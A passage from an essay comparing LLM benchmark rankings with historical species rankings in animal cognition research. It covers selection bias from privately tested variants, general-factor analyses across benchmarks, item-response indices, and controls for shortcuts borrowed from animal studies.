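Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated these correlations on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six benchmarks. The correlations were about 0.5 between models from different developers and typically 0.71 between models in the same family. With *σ* at 1.8, the difference between two models has a standard error of 1.8 points if they come from different developers and 1.4 if they belong to the same family, compared with 2.5 if their errors were independent.

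The leading models often score so close together that this extra precision isn't enough to separate them. The top two entries on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 problems. They solved 378 of the same problems and failed the same 86, so each solved 18 that the other did not. Among the top 30 entries, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the 29 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. On a larger set of 2,294 problems, where the entries' scores were much further apart, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. Yang and Chen found no statistically significant difference in 391 of 394 neighbouring pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

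### Choosing a variant after seeing its score

Psychologists decided which species to compare, whereas AI developers decide which of their own models to enter on a leaderboard and can sometimes see the scores first. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4.

Publishing only the best of several scores creates a bias even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten such variants, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error of 1.8 points. The average of the ten scores is fair, but the highest of ten normal errors is expected to be 1.54 standard errors above zero:

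$$1.54 \times 1.8 \approx 2.8 \text{ points}.$$

The published score will be 2.8 points too high on average. The bias is smaller when variants resemble each other, as they usually do, because their errors are then correlated. A correlation of *r* multiplies the bias by √(1 − *r*).

| Equally good variants tested | Expected bias with independent errors | Expected bias with a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
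| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |

Outsiders can't easily apply this correction because they don't know how many variants there were or how strongly their scores correlate. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 variants could require a significance test as strict as the one for anywhere from 5 to 19 independent variants. They also trained five sibling models and found a correlation of 0.46 or 0.92 between the models' overall scores, depending on whether they treated questions from the same subject as separate pieces of evidence.

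### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper with several authors from the AI company Cohere, tested the effect on the real platform. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing many variants raised the best score by as much as 100 points.

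LMArena, which runs the platform, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies had scored within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from this kind of error.

LMArena had a better objection to the simulation. The researchers had chosen how much the simulated variants differ, and the result depends on that choice. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes two effects, because a developer may pick a variant that scored well by luck or one that voters prefer. Finding variants that voters prefer is part of what a leaderboard is for. LMArena estimated the effect of luck alone at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and expected it to disappear as new votes came in.

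This distinction is right, and the simulation doesn't show how large the bias is on the real platform. But picking a variant that is truly better can still mislead someone who wants to compare developers. A developer whose models are worse on average can rank higher if it enters the best of 27 variants and a rival enters its only one. The ranking is then poor evidence that the winner has better training methods.

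The two sides also disagreed about who could test multiple variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies, while LMArena says any developer could test as many variants as the platform had room for. LMArena stated publicly in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. But in its reply it promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, so smaller developers may not have known they could.

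The platform, now called Arena, still allows this. Under its policy updated in April 2026, a privately tested model's score is preliminary until the model collects enough new votes after release. This is a good way to correct for luck, because the new votes played no part in choosing the variant. A benchmark with fixed questions needs new questions to do the same, because questions that happened to suit the model will still suit it when it is run again.

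Selection also inflates scores when nobody tests in private, because the model at the top of a table is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation by repeatedly drawing a smaller random set of tasks from a benchmark and ranking the models on it. They measured how far each winner's score on the smaller set exceeded its score on the full benchmark, then scaled the result to the full number of tasks. For the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, at 79.2%, they estimated an inflation of 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were under 0.9 points. Several of the records were therefore weak evidence of progress, though the leaders may still be the best models.

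### Changing one ingredient

The leading models from different developers differ in size, data, training methods and much else, so comparing them can show that one scores higher but not why. Hodos and Campbell objected to this kind of comparison among animals, such as a goldfish, a pigeon and a rat.

Researchers can test what causes a difference in scores by training checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that differ in one ingredient. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment with versions of a model in which data from Chatbot Arena made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mixture, with the total amount of training fixed. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built to resemble the platform, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Scores on other tasks barely improved.

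This experiment is much better evidence about the effect of data than any comparison of rival companies' models, but it has limits. Because the total amount of data was fixed, the experiment measured the effect of replacing other data with Arena data. Two training runs with the same recipe can also turn out differently, so a careful experimenter repeats each one. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard consists of 500 fixed prompts with an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes on the platform. Even if it doesn't, the Arena data could still have caused the gain on Arena-Hard.

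A result from one kind of model may not hold for another, just as one turtle could not represent all reptiles. Yang and Chen trained six families of sibling models to measure how strongly the siblings' errors were correlated. The typical correlation was between 0.42 and 0.58 in the five families trained on example answers, and 0.81 in the sixth, which was trained on preferences between answers. Studying only the sixth would have led researchers to badly underestimate how much selection can inflate scores in the others. Single-ingredient experiments therefore need to be repeated on several base models, and outsiders can do this only with open models.

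### Where models differ from species

Researchers who study how an ability changed along a line of descent have an advantage over Bitterman, because a model's ancestors may still exist and can then be tested alongside it. OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, for example, both descend from Mistral 7B, which anyone can still download. Yax and colleagues list surviving ancestors as a difficulty for their own method, though, because it places every model at the tip of a branch.

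A developer builds each version of a model to improve on the last, so the versions form a real sequence, unlike the species ordered from fish to monkey. This is true even when the developer trains a new version from scratch. Rising scores under the same test conditions are evidence of that developer's progress. They don't show how the developer compares with others, and a new version can be worse at things the developer wasn't trying to improve.

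The conditions have to stay the same because scores can rise without a new model. Three entries on SWE-bench Verified list the same scaffold, EPAM AI/Run, and the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems. The scaffold probably improved between entries. Part of the rise may have come from the model, since Anthropic released two versions under that name in 2024 and the leaderboard's labels don't reliably show which one was used.

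AI developers have records of their models' ancestry, whereas biologists have to reconstruct ancestry from fossils and genes. Developers could publish which base weights a model came from, which other models' answers it learned from, and how many variants they tested before release. Some already publish part of this. Yang and Chen used the base models that submitters had declared to identify 45 families on a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

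Voluntary records will have gaps, and a developer that trained its model on a rival's answers has little reason to say so. Comparing outputs, as PhyloLM does, could help outsiders identify models that may be related. It would flag a pair like text-unicorn and Palmyra, but it couldn't show whether one model came from the other or both were trained on the same data.

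## Whether many tests add up to one scale of ability

Most of the faults described so far affect one test at a time. Rats did badly in Harlow's task because it relied on sight, and a language model may lose points because one benchmark requires an awkward answer format. Defenders of rankings can reply that these faults favor different subjects on different tests, so they should largely cancel across many tests. A subject that comes out ahead on nearly all of them probably has more of something they all require. This is the best argument for ranking animals or models, but tests can also share faults, and combining tests doesn't cancel those.

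### How a general factor is extracted

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence explains this. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests.

To find a single scale of ability, a researcher gives several tests to many subjects and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. In the simplest method, the researcher then finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation among subjects as possible. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. Here is a made-up example with four tests.

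| | Algebra | Geometry | Vocabulary | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Vocabulary | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Grammar | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 2.6, so the first component weights the four tests equally and explains 2.6 / 4 = 65% of the variance. The table also has two clusters, and a second component, which contrasts the mathematics tests with the language tests, explains another 25%. If all six correlations were 0.53 instead, there would be no clusters, but the first component would still explain 65%. So although 65% looks like a strong general factor, we can't tell from that percentage alone whether the tests measure one ability or two related ones.

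A general factor also does not have to correspond to any one thing in the mind. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the statistical pattern, which is well established in people, from the theory that one capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival theory in 1916, that each test draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them. The factor also describes a group of subjects and, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out, doesn't measure how general any one subject's abilities are.

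### The order of the primates

Deaner and colleagues looked for a general difference among primates by combining published experiments. They found 30 procedures covering nine kinds of task, including string problems, learning sets, reversal learning and remembering where food was hidden. Together the experiments had tested 24 genera, or groups of closely related species. The researchers compared animals only within a procedure, and tried to leave out those with unusual upbringing or experience. They then modelled the performance of genus *i* in procedure *j* as

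$$Z_{ij} = \theta_i + \eta_{i,g(j)} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here *θ* is the overall ability of the genus, *η* is any special strength or weakness in that kind of task, and *ε* is error. If primates mainly had separate, specialised abilities, *η* should strongly affect performance. None of the special strengths was statistically significant, while overall ability differed clearly between genera. Great apes did better than every other group.

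Ranking genera by overall ability alone gave the right order for 194 of 229 pairs, or 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers fitted the model to those same pairs, so this was not a test on new data. They also left out procedures in which no genus clearly did better than another, so the 85% applies only to tasks that separated primates. Some genera had very few subjects, and in one memory experiment a single orang-utan represented its genus.

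Combining tests can correct for a fault in one of them. Macaques beat chimpanzees, gorillas and orang-utans on a version of Harlow's task with the objects inside Plexiglas bins, but a later experiment found that the bins distracted some species. Ranking primates by that test alone would have put macaques first, but in the combined analysis the other results outweighed it.

This success is compatible with the earlier failures. Thorndike, Fink and Bitterman compared animals as different as fish, turtles and monkeys, usually on one or two tasks. Deaner and colleagues chose primates because most of them rely on sight and use their hands well, so the same test suits them better. Macaques see about as well as great apes, so eyesight is a poor explanation for the apes' lead. The result also matches part of Warren's graph, where rhesus monkeys, which are macaques, ranked above marmosets. It doesn't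 support the rest of the graph, which ranked cats and rats below the monkeys.

Nearly all the tasks required sight and some use of the hands, and none was social. Overall ability was strongly related to manual skill, although many tasks only required the animals to uncover a food well, which almost all of them could do. Deaner and colleagues admit that they may have measured a general ability to solve *visual* problems. Nobody had checked whether lemurs, for example, would do better at learning sets with smells, as rats did.

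### Evidence from other animals, and the critics

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed evidence from differences among individuals of one species and from differences between species. In mice, one factor typically explains 30% to 40% of the variation in test scores, about as much as in people. To check whether this factor reflected only boldness or physical fitness, researchers gave 43 mice a set of learning tests and took 21 other measurements, including running speed, balance and signs of fear. General activity, senses, movement and fear did not explain the factor. Mice that explored more did score higher, but in later experiments, drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their scores. This is much better evidence than a correlation between tests alone, because the researchers directly measured other traits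 likely to affect the scores.

Between species, the best support for Deaner's order comes from Simon Reader and colleagues, who compiled reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and getting at hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor explained 65% of the variance, and it correlated with the order from the laboratory tests. A shared quirk of laboratory apparatus can't easily explain this correlation, because the reports are a different kind of record.

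Studies that gave the same tests to individuals from several species have mostly failed to find a general factor. Burkart and colleagues cite one with 23 great apes and another with 99 animals from seven primate species. The second study, *A Modular Mind?*, also describes another group's experiment, in which differences between macaques and baboons depended on the kind of task. Burkart and colleagues suggest that the factor did not show because individual animals' scores are too noisy and the species in these studies were too alike in general ability. If they are right, a general factor is easiest to find when the sample includes very different species.

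Whether a general factor appears can also depend on the statistical method. When 99 chimpanzees took 13 tests, one standard analysis of their scores seemed to show no general factor, while another found one. The first used rotation, which redistributes the variation so that each factor is tied to fewer tests. Small samples add to the uncertainty. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* notes that researchers keep reporting general factors in animals even where many tasks are hardly related. In each of three studies, 6 to 12 of the 15 pairs of tasks had correlations below 0.25.

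More recent studies have looked for a common factor in other animals. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, built a set of tests for pigeons because experimenters often give pigeons and primates similar tasks. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* also found a common factor in dogs, but treats it as only a statistical construct until other evidence supports it.

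Juliane Bräuer and Natalie Uomini reject the idea that a species strong in one mental skill will be strong in the others. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, reports that their review describes chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows as highly sophisticated in one area but poor in others that researchers had thought were linked. This is strong evidence against a single scale for all animals, but weaker evidence against a ranking of primates, because only one of the three species is a primate.

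### One factor across benchmarks

Scores on AI benchmarks are strongly correlated too. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and found that all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks in his main analysis. He also cites work by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac with 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used results from Artificial Analysis. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead gave 54 open models text versions of tests from human psychology. The share of variance explained by the first factor or component varied widely.

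| Source | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% |

In people, the figure is usually between 40% and 60%. Burkart and colleagues explain that a more varied sample raises the figure, so twenty primates ranging from lemurs to apes will produce a stronger factor than twenty species of one genus. Samples of models are often extremely varied, because a model from 2025 is better than one from 2020 at almost everything. A higher figure for models therefore doesn't show that their intelligence is more unified than people's.

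Suppose that within each generation of models, scores on five tests have a variance of 1 and a correlation of only 0.2. The first component then explains (1 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 36% of the variance. Now pool several generations, and suppose that progress between them adds a variance of 4, which raises or lowers all five scores together. The correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.2 + 4}{1 + 4} = 0.84,$$

and the first component explains 87%. Nothing about the models within a generation has changed.

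Krakauer analysed earlier and later models separately. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models have become more specialised since developers began training them to reason at length. But the later group contained only four models, so the first component had to explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were. The fall is therefore weak evidence of specialisation.

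The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as between those in the same category (0.79), which is what a general factor would produce. However, Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that including models released years apart inflates some of these correlations.

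Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and Hao found three while Ilić and Gignac found one, and attributes the difference partly to the lack of a set of tests that covers all the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A simple average of benchmark scores is unfair when models have taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles this with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

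Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects from model *m* on benchmark *b*:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A program searches for the values that best fit all the published scores at once. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

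Two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The formula gives each model a single capability value, so it always ranks the models in one order, even if they have different strengths. If one model is better at coding and another is equally far ahead at mathematics, adding coding benchmarks to the index will put the first one ahead. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explained about half the variance in the scores behind the index, with positive weights for all the benchmarks. The remaining variance is partly noise, but it also contains a second pattern, which Epoch AI called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude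 models.

Problems with the scores also affect the index. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. A model tested at more settings therefore has more chances of a lucky result. Epoch AI lists making scores comparable as future work.

The best way to check such an index is to see whether it predicts results that weren't used to build it. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), compared the combined scale with results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. According to one reader's notes on the paper, the combined scale predicted those results better than a typical single benchmark, which explained 62% of the variance. That supports combining tests, although no single benchmark had scores for more than 13 of the models with METR results.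 According to the notes, the scale's prediction errors also form patterns, as they would if one number left out something systematic.

### Hardt's argument about order

Moritz Hardt, who helped develop the method of giving every model the same training before a test, defends rankings in a different way. Quanta Magazine reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. Part of his explanation is that models can keep the same order on new data even when their scores change.

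The main evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was the leading test of image recognition in the 2010s. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but they stayed in nearly the same order. For *ImageNot* (2024), Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it in other ways. They retrained well-known ImageNet model designs on it and found that the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

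We would expect this result if the new photographs are harder for every model by about the same amount. The result is good evidence that a flawed benchmark can still identify better designs. But the ImageNet models had mostly learned from the same training photographs, and Salaudeen and Hardt trained every design on the same new data. Language model developers choose their own training data, and some prepare their models for the popular tests much more than others. When researchers gave older and newer language models the same practice, the newer models' lead on two benchmarks almost vanished. Hardt's argument therefore applies best to models with similar preparation and to differences larger than the usual gap between adjacent models on a leaderboard.

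### Several abilities inside one benchmark

An index of many benchmarks treats each one as a single test, but the questions within a benchmark may measure different things. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026, checks for this by applying item response theory to individual questions and allowing each model more than one ability. The researchers analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. They found two main dimensions, which they identified as safety and general reasoning, although the method used no information about what each benchmark was for.

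Some benchmarks did not measure what their names or categories suggest. BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, was more closely related to reasoning. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong by losing track of who did what. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and gives a better score to models that lack it or refuse to share it. Models that reasoned better tended to score lower, so averaging WMDP into a safety score partly penalises a model for being capable.

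BenchMIRT also gives the general factor some support, since one dimension was enough for the six general reasoning benchmarks. But the two dimensions partly reflect the choice of tests, because the other ten benchmarks came from a safety collection. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models in many languages, found less unity in reasoning. Models that did well on one knowledge test tended to do well on another, but strength in mathematics did not carry over to common sense or to working out what a word refers to.

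### Psychological tests for models

CogBattery tested a wider range of abilities, with 13 tasks drawn from research on working memory, cognitive control, memory for events, social reasoning and the ability to judge one's own answers. The first component explained 39% of the variance and was strongly correlated with the logarithm of model size (0.80). When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from each task, the first component explained 27%. Thirteen unrelated tasks would each account for about 8%, though chance would push the largest component somewhat higher. So size explains a good part of the component, but apparently not all of it.

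The researchers then tested whether the five psychological categories help to predict scores. They left out one of the 23 model families at a time and predicted its score on each task from the first component of the other twelve tasks. Adding the scores on tasks from the same category reduced the error by only 3%, which could easily be chance, since about 15% of all possible groupings did at least as well. Models may still have separate abilities, but a label such as "working memory" on a test for models needs its own evidence, even if the test works well in people.

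One of the tasks shows how an incidental demand can affect such an analysis. A model had to classify a string of letters and then bet one or two sweets on its answer, to test how well it could judge its own accuracy. But 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet, including Gemma3 27B, which classified 87% of the strings correctly and always bet low. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B, 30 of 51 models nearly always chose the same letter, whichever bet it stood for, so the bets mostly measured a preference for a label.

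*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments from 100 papers, converted to a standard format, and compared the models' average answers with people's. The experiments posed common-sense problems about subjects such as blame, cause and effect, other people's intentions, and how objects move. On the text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variance in human answers, compared with 93% for a second group of people. On the video experiments, the figures were 43% and 92%. From April 2024 to April 2026, models' scores on this measure rose much more slowly than their scores on GPQA, MATH and HumanEval, which test science, mathematics and programming.

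CogGym measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's, not whether they are correct. Many of its questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no correct answer. Only 11 of the experiments came with published accuracy figures. On those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stronger models have come out since the tests.

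Slower progress on common sense is also consistent with a general factor, which requires the same models to be ahead on different tests, but not by the same amount. Among the open models, larger ones matched people's answers better too, with a correlation of 0.81 on the text experiments. However, CogGym shows that a scale built mainly from mathematics, science and code can overstate how much models have improved at other things.

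### What produces the factor in models

The most obvious explanation for a general factor in models is a shared ability, such as reasoning, that helps with many tests. Another possible explanation is that many separate skills improve together as models get larger and are trained on more text. Similarly, among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary and arithmetic because all three increase with age. The factor could also come from incidental requirements shared by the tests, such as following written instructions or giving an answer a program can mark.

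Growth is clearly part of the explanation, given Hou and colleagues' results on size and the effect of pooling models from different years. This undermines the inference that one underlying capacity is responsible, but it doesn't make the ranking wrong. A larger model that has improved at every skill separately is still better at all of them, just as a fifteen-year-old usually beats a five-year-old at both reading and sums.

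Shared incidental demands are a more serious threat, because correlations can't reveal them. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the variance on each test comes from the ability of interest, a fraction *s* comes from an incidental skill that all the tests require, and the rest is specific to the test. If the ability and the incidental skill are independent, the correlation between any two tests is

$$r = a + s.$$

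A correlation of 0.5 could come entirely from the ability or entirely from the incidental skill. In either case the same general factor appears.

More tests can't solve this, for the same reason that a longer test couldn't in the first section's example. Averaging many tests cancels the errors that vary between them, but a model that is weaker in the incidental skill still loses points on every test.

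Hu and Frank found that incidental demands tend to reduce the performance of small models more than that of large ones. If all the tests have such demands, they will strengthen the general factor and its correlation with size. Popular benchmarks may also share a bias because developers choose training data with all of them in mind. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises this problem for trends over time. Both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's measure showed faster progress in 2024, but a fault common to both measures could also produce this agreement.

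Agreement between tests is more convincing when the tests have little in common except the ability they measure. This is why the match between laboratory tests and field reports is good evidence about primates. Zhang and colleagues found the closest equivalent for models: benchmark rankings after equal training matched a ranking of base models by how well they predicted new text. Predicting text involves no instructions or answer format, so a shared format can't easily explain the match, although growth in model size could. The match was weaker for the instruction-trained models that most people use.

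### Whether model rankings are sounder than species rankings

Model rankings are sounder in several ways than the old species rankings. Fink ranked species using one maze and tested only one goat, whereas a combined index of models draws on dozens of benchmarks, many with hundreds or thousands of questions. Language models also have more in common than fish and monkeys do. They all take in and produce text, and hunger doesn't affect their scores. In this respect they are more like Deaner's primates, and the evidence similarly supports the conclusion that some broad groups do better than others on a wide range of tests.

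A person choosing a model for a particular job needs only a test that resembles the job, not a general factor. When no such test exists, a combined index gives a reasonable first guess, since models that do well on many tests usually do well on the next one. The index is useful for choosing between an old small model and a new large one, but much less so for choosing between two leading models whose scores differ by a point.

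It is reasonable to claim that one model has more of a particular ability than another when it is well ahead on several tests that measure the ability in different ways. A higher position on the index is not enough. BenchMIRT and CogBattery both found tests that measured something other than the ability they were named for, and a general factor can hide this because a mislabelled test may still correlate with all the others.

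If one model is clearly ahead of another on nearly every kind of test, we can call it more capable across that range without settling what the general factor is. The leading models seldom differ in this way, so their order depends on which benchmarks we choose and how we weight them, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

The single scale works even less well when it includes people. The post *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to place human test-takers on Epoch AI's scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty fits both. The post's solution is to give every test-taker four abilities instead of one.

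## Which safeguards from animal research work for AI models

Combining many tests doesn't remove a fault that they all share, so testers also need ways to find and correct the faults in each test. Animal researchers developed several such safeguards. Most can be used on language models, and some are far easier to use on a model than on an animal. But a safeguard that exposes a flaw in one model's score doesn't necessarily correct the ranking of several models, and there is much less evidence that these safeguards correct rankings.

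### Systematic variation

Nobody can make a rat and a fish equally hungry, so Bitterman suggested testing each species at different levels of hunger to see whether the difference in their results remains. Repeating a test under many different conditions in this way is called *systematic variation*.

In one of his examples, a fish called the African mouthbreeder reversed a well-known result in rats. Rats that found food on a random half of their training runs keep running longer, once the food stops, than rats that found food every time. Among the mouthbreeders, those that had received food every time persisted longer. A difference in hunger between the fish and the rats might have explained this, so the experimenters kept some fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier. They got the same result at both levels, which makes hunger an unlikely explanation. The attractiveness of the food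 or the effort of striking the target could still explain the reversal, and each would need its own test.

The number of tests grows quickly because conditions can interact. Six conditions at three levels each make

$$3^6 = 729$$

combinations. With eight animals in each, an experimenter would need 5,832 fish and then as many rats, since an animal that has learned a task can't start again as a beginner. Bitterman admitted that researchers would be tempted to test only a sample of the combinations. He also suggested using other results to decide when to stop. If intensive research had failed to find an effect in either goldfish or pigeons, for example, he would need less evidence that turtles lacked it too.

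He added that the effect must appear reliably in the species that is supposed to have it. Rats trained long after they have mastered a choice sometimes learn to reverse it faster, but more often they don't. So two experiments in which fish didn't show this effect are poor evidence that fish and rats differ.

Giving a language model a 500-question test in each of the 729 combinations takes 364,500 automated runs. At one cent a run, that would cost $3,645, although long agent tasks at a dollar each would cost a hundred times as much. Every run can start from the same state, because the model keeps no memory of the last one unless the tester supplies it. The tester doesn't need to run every combination, because a random sample of 100 is enough to estimate how often one model beats another across all 729, with a standard error of at most five percentage points.

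Published studies have varied far fewer conditions, mostly prompt wording, and the order of models settled in some of them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared rewordings of a judge's instructions and found that the order of four models never changed on a test of conversation. On the reading-comprehension task described earlier, models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons. Yet the rewordings seem to have had little effect on how well the judge agreed with people, so two sets of instructions can apparently produce similar agreement but different rankings.

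Varying the conditions can also help locate a fault. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested models with many prompt templates and marked the answers both by rigid rules and with a language model as judge. Scores and rankings depended heavily on the prompt under the rigid rules, but were much more stable with the judge. Many of the apparent failures had been correct answers that didn't fit the rules. But the judge's instructions then become another condition to vary, as the reading-comprehension result shows.

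The other prompt studies described earlier also had mixed results. In MÖVE, mostly the middle of the ranking moved, while most of the rankings in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* changed. So systematic variation is good for showing which parts of a ranking to trust, but it can't always produce a complete order. When two models keep changing places, it is more accurate to report a tie.

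### Transfer tests and controls for shortcuts

A German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. A commission investigated him in 1904 and concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer and when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans had been stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression.

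Pfungst had to guess how Hans might answer correctly without doing arithmetic, and then test him with that method ruled out. Asking more arithmetic questions would not have shown that Hans couldn't do arithmetic. A transfer test applies the same reasoning to learned rules. For example, experimenters gave pigeons new stimuli to see whether the birds had learned a matching rule.

Rane and colleagues draw five principles from animal research. The first is to design controls as if trying to refute one's own explanation. In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees picked the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time, but further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about particular pictures.

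The second principle is to vary the material. Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace tested whether macaques could judge the number of items in a picture. More items usually cover a larger area, so the researchers kept the total area constant. But then the items were smaller in pictures that had more of them, which gave the monkeys a different clue. The researchers used seven sets of pictures to rule out such clues.

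The third principle is to study the kinds of errors a subject makes as well as its score. The fourth is to keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism that produces it. For example, adult meerkats give young pups injured prey, and researchers can call this "functional" teaching without claiming that the adults know what the pups don't know. The fifth is to "meet the organism where it is", which means adapting the test to the subject while noting its general limitations.

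To demonstrate the principles, Rane and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on *transitive inference*, which is reasoning that if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A must be bigger than C. Researchers have studied it in children, rats, pigeons and wasps.

In the first experiment, a prompt gave the order of seven items as six neighbouring pairs, from A and B to F and G. The model then had to say which of two items was bigger. The researchers wrote the comparisons with either "bigger than" or the symbol ">", and used three kinds of list: animals in their true order of size, animals in reverse order, and random strings of characters. With reversed lists, the model had to treat a mouse, for example, as bigger than an elephant.

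The second experiment came closer to an animal test. The model saw two words, chose one and learned only whether its choice was correct. In the pair A and B, A was always correct. In the pair B and C, B was always correct, and so on through seven words. After ten trials with each of the six pairs, the model faced new pairs such as B and F. The pair A and G is a poor test because A had always been correct and G always wrong, so a subject could choose correctly without any inference. B and F avoid this problem because each had been correct in one pair and wrong in another.

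| Test | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple questions, such as A against C | 100% |
| Seven animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Seven words learned by trial and error | 40%, about chance |

GPT-4o scored 92% on random strings, where knowledge of animals was no use, so it could make transitive inferences from a written list. This result doesn't quite support Rane and colleagues' conclusion that the model lacks a general ability to make such inferences. Its lower score on reversed lists may mean that its knowledge of animals interfered, which is a real weakness but a different one from lacking the ability.

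The trial-and-error test also requires the subject to realise that the separate pairs form a single order. Goto (2025), a review of methods for comparing people with other animals, describes a similar test in which adult humans performed at chance when the experimenters limited their awareness of the order. Pigeons have done better than chance on such a test. By the standard applied to GPT-4o, pigeons would have transitive inference and some adults would lack it. The GPT-4o experiment needed to test people under the same conditions and to use more versions of the trial-and-error task.

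The study is still good evidence that a model can score perfectly on simple questions and yet depend on the material, although newer models have long since overtaken the one it tested. Because it tested only one model, it can't show whether these controls improve rankings. A control changes the order only if some models rely on the shortcut more than others.

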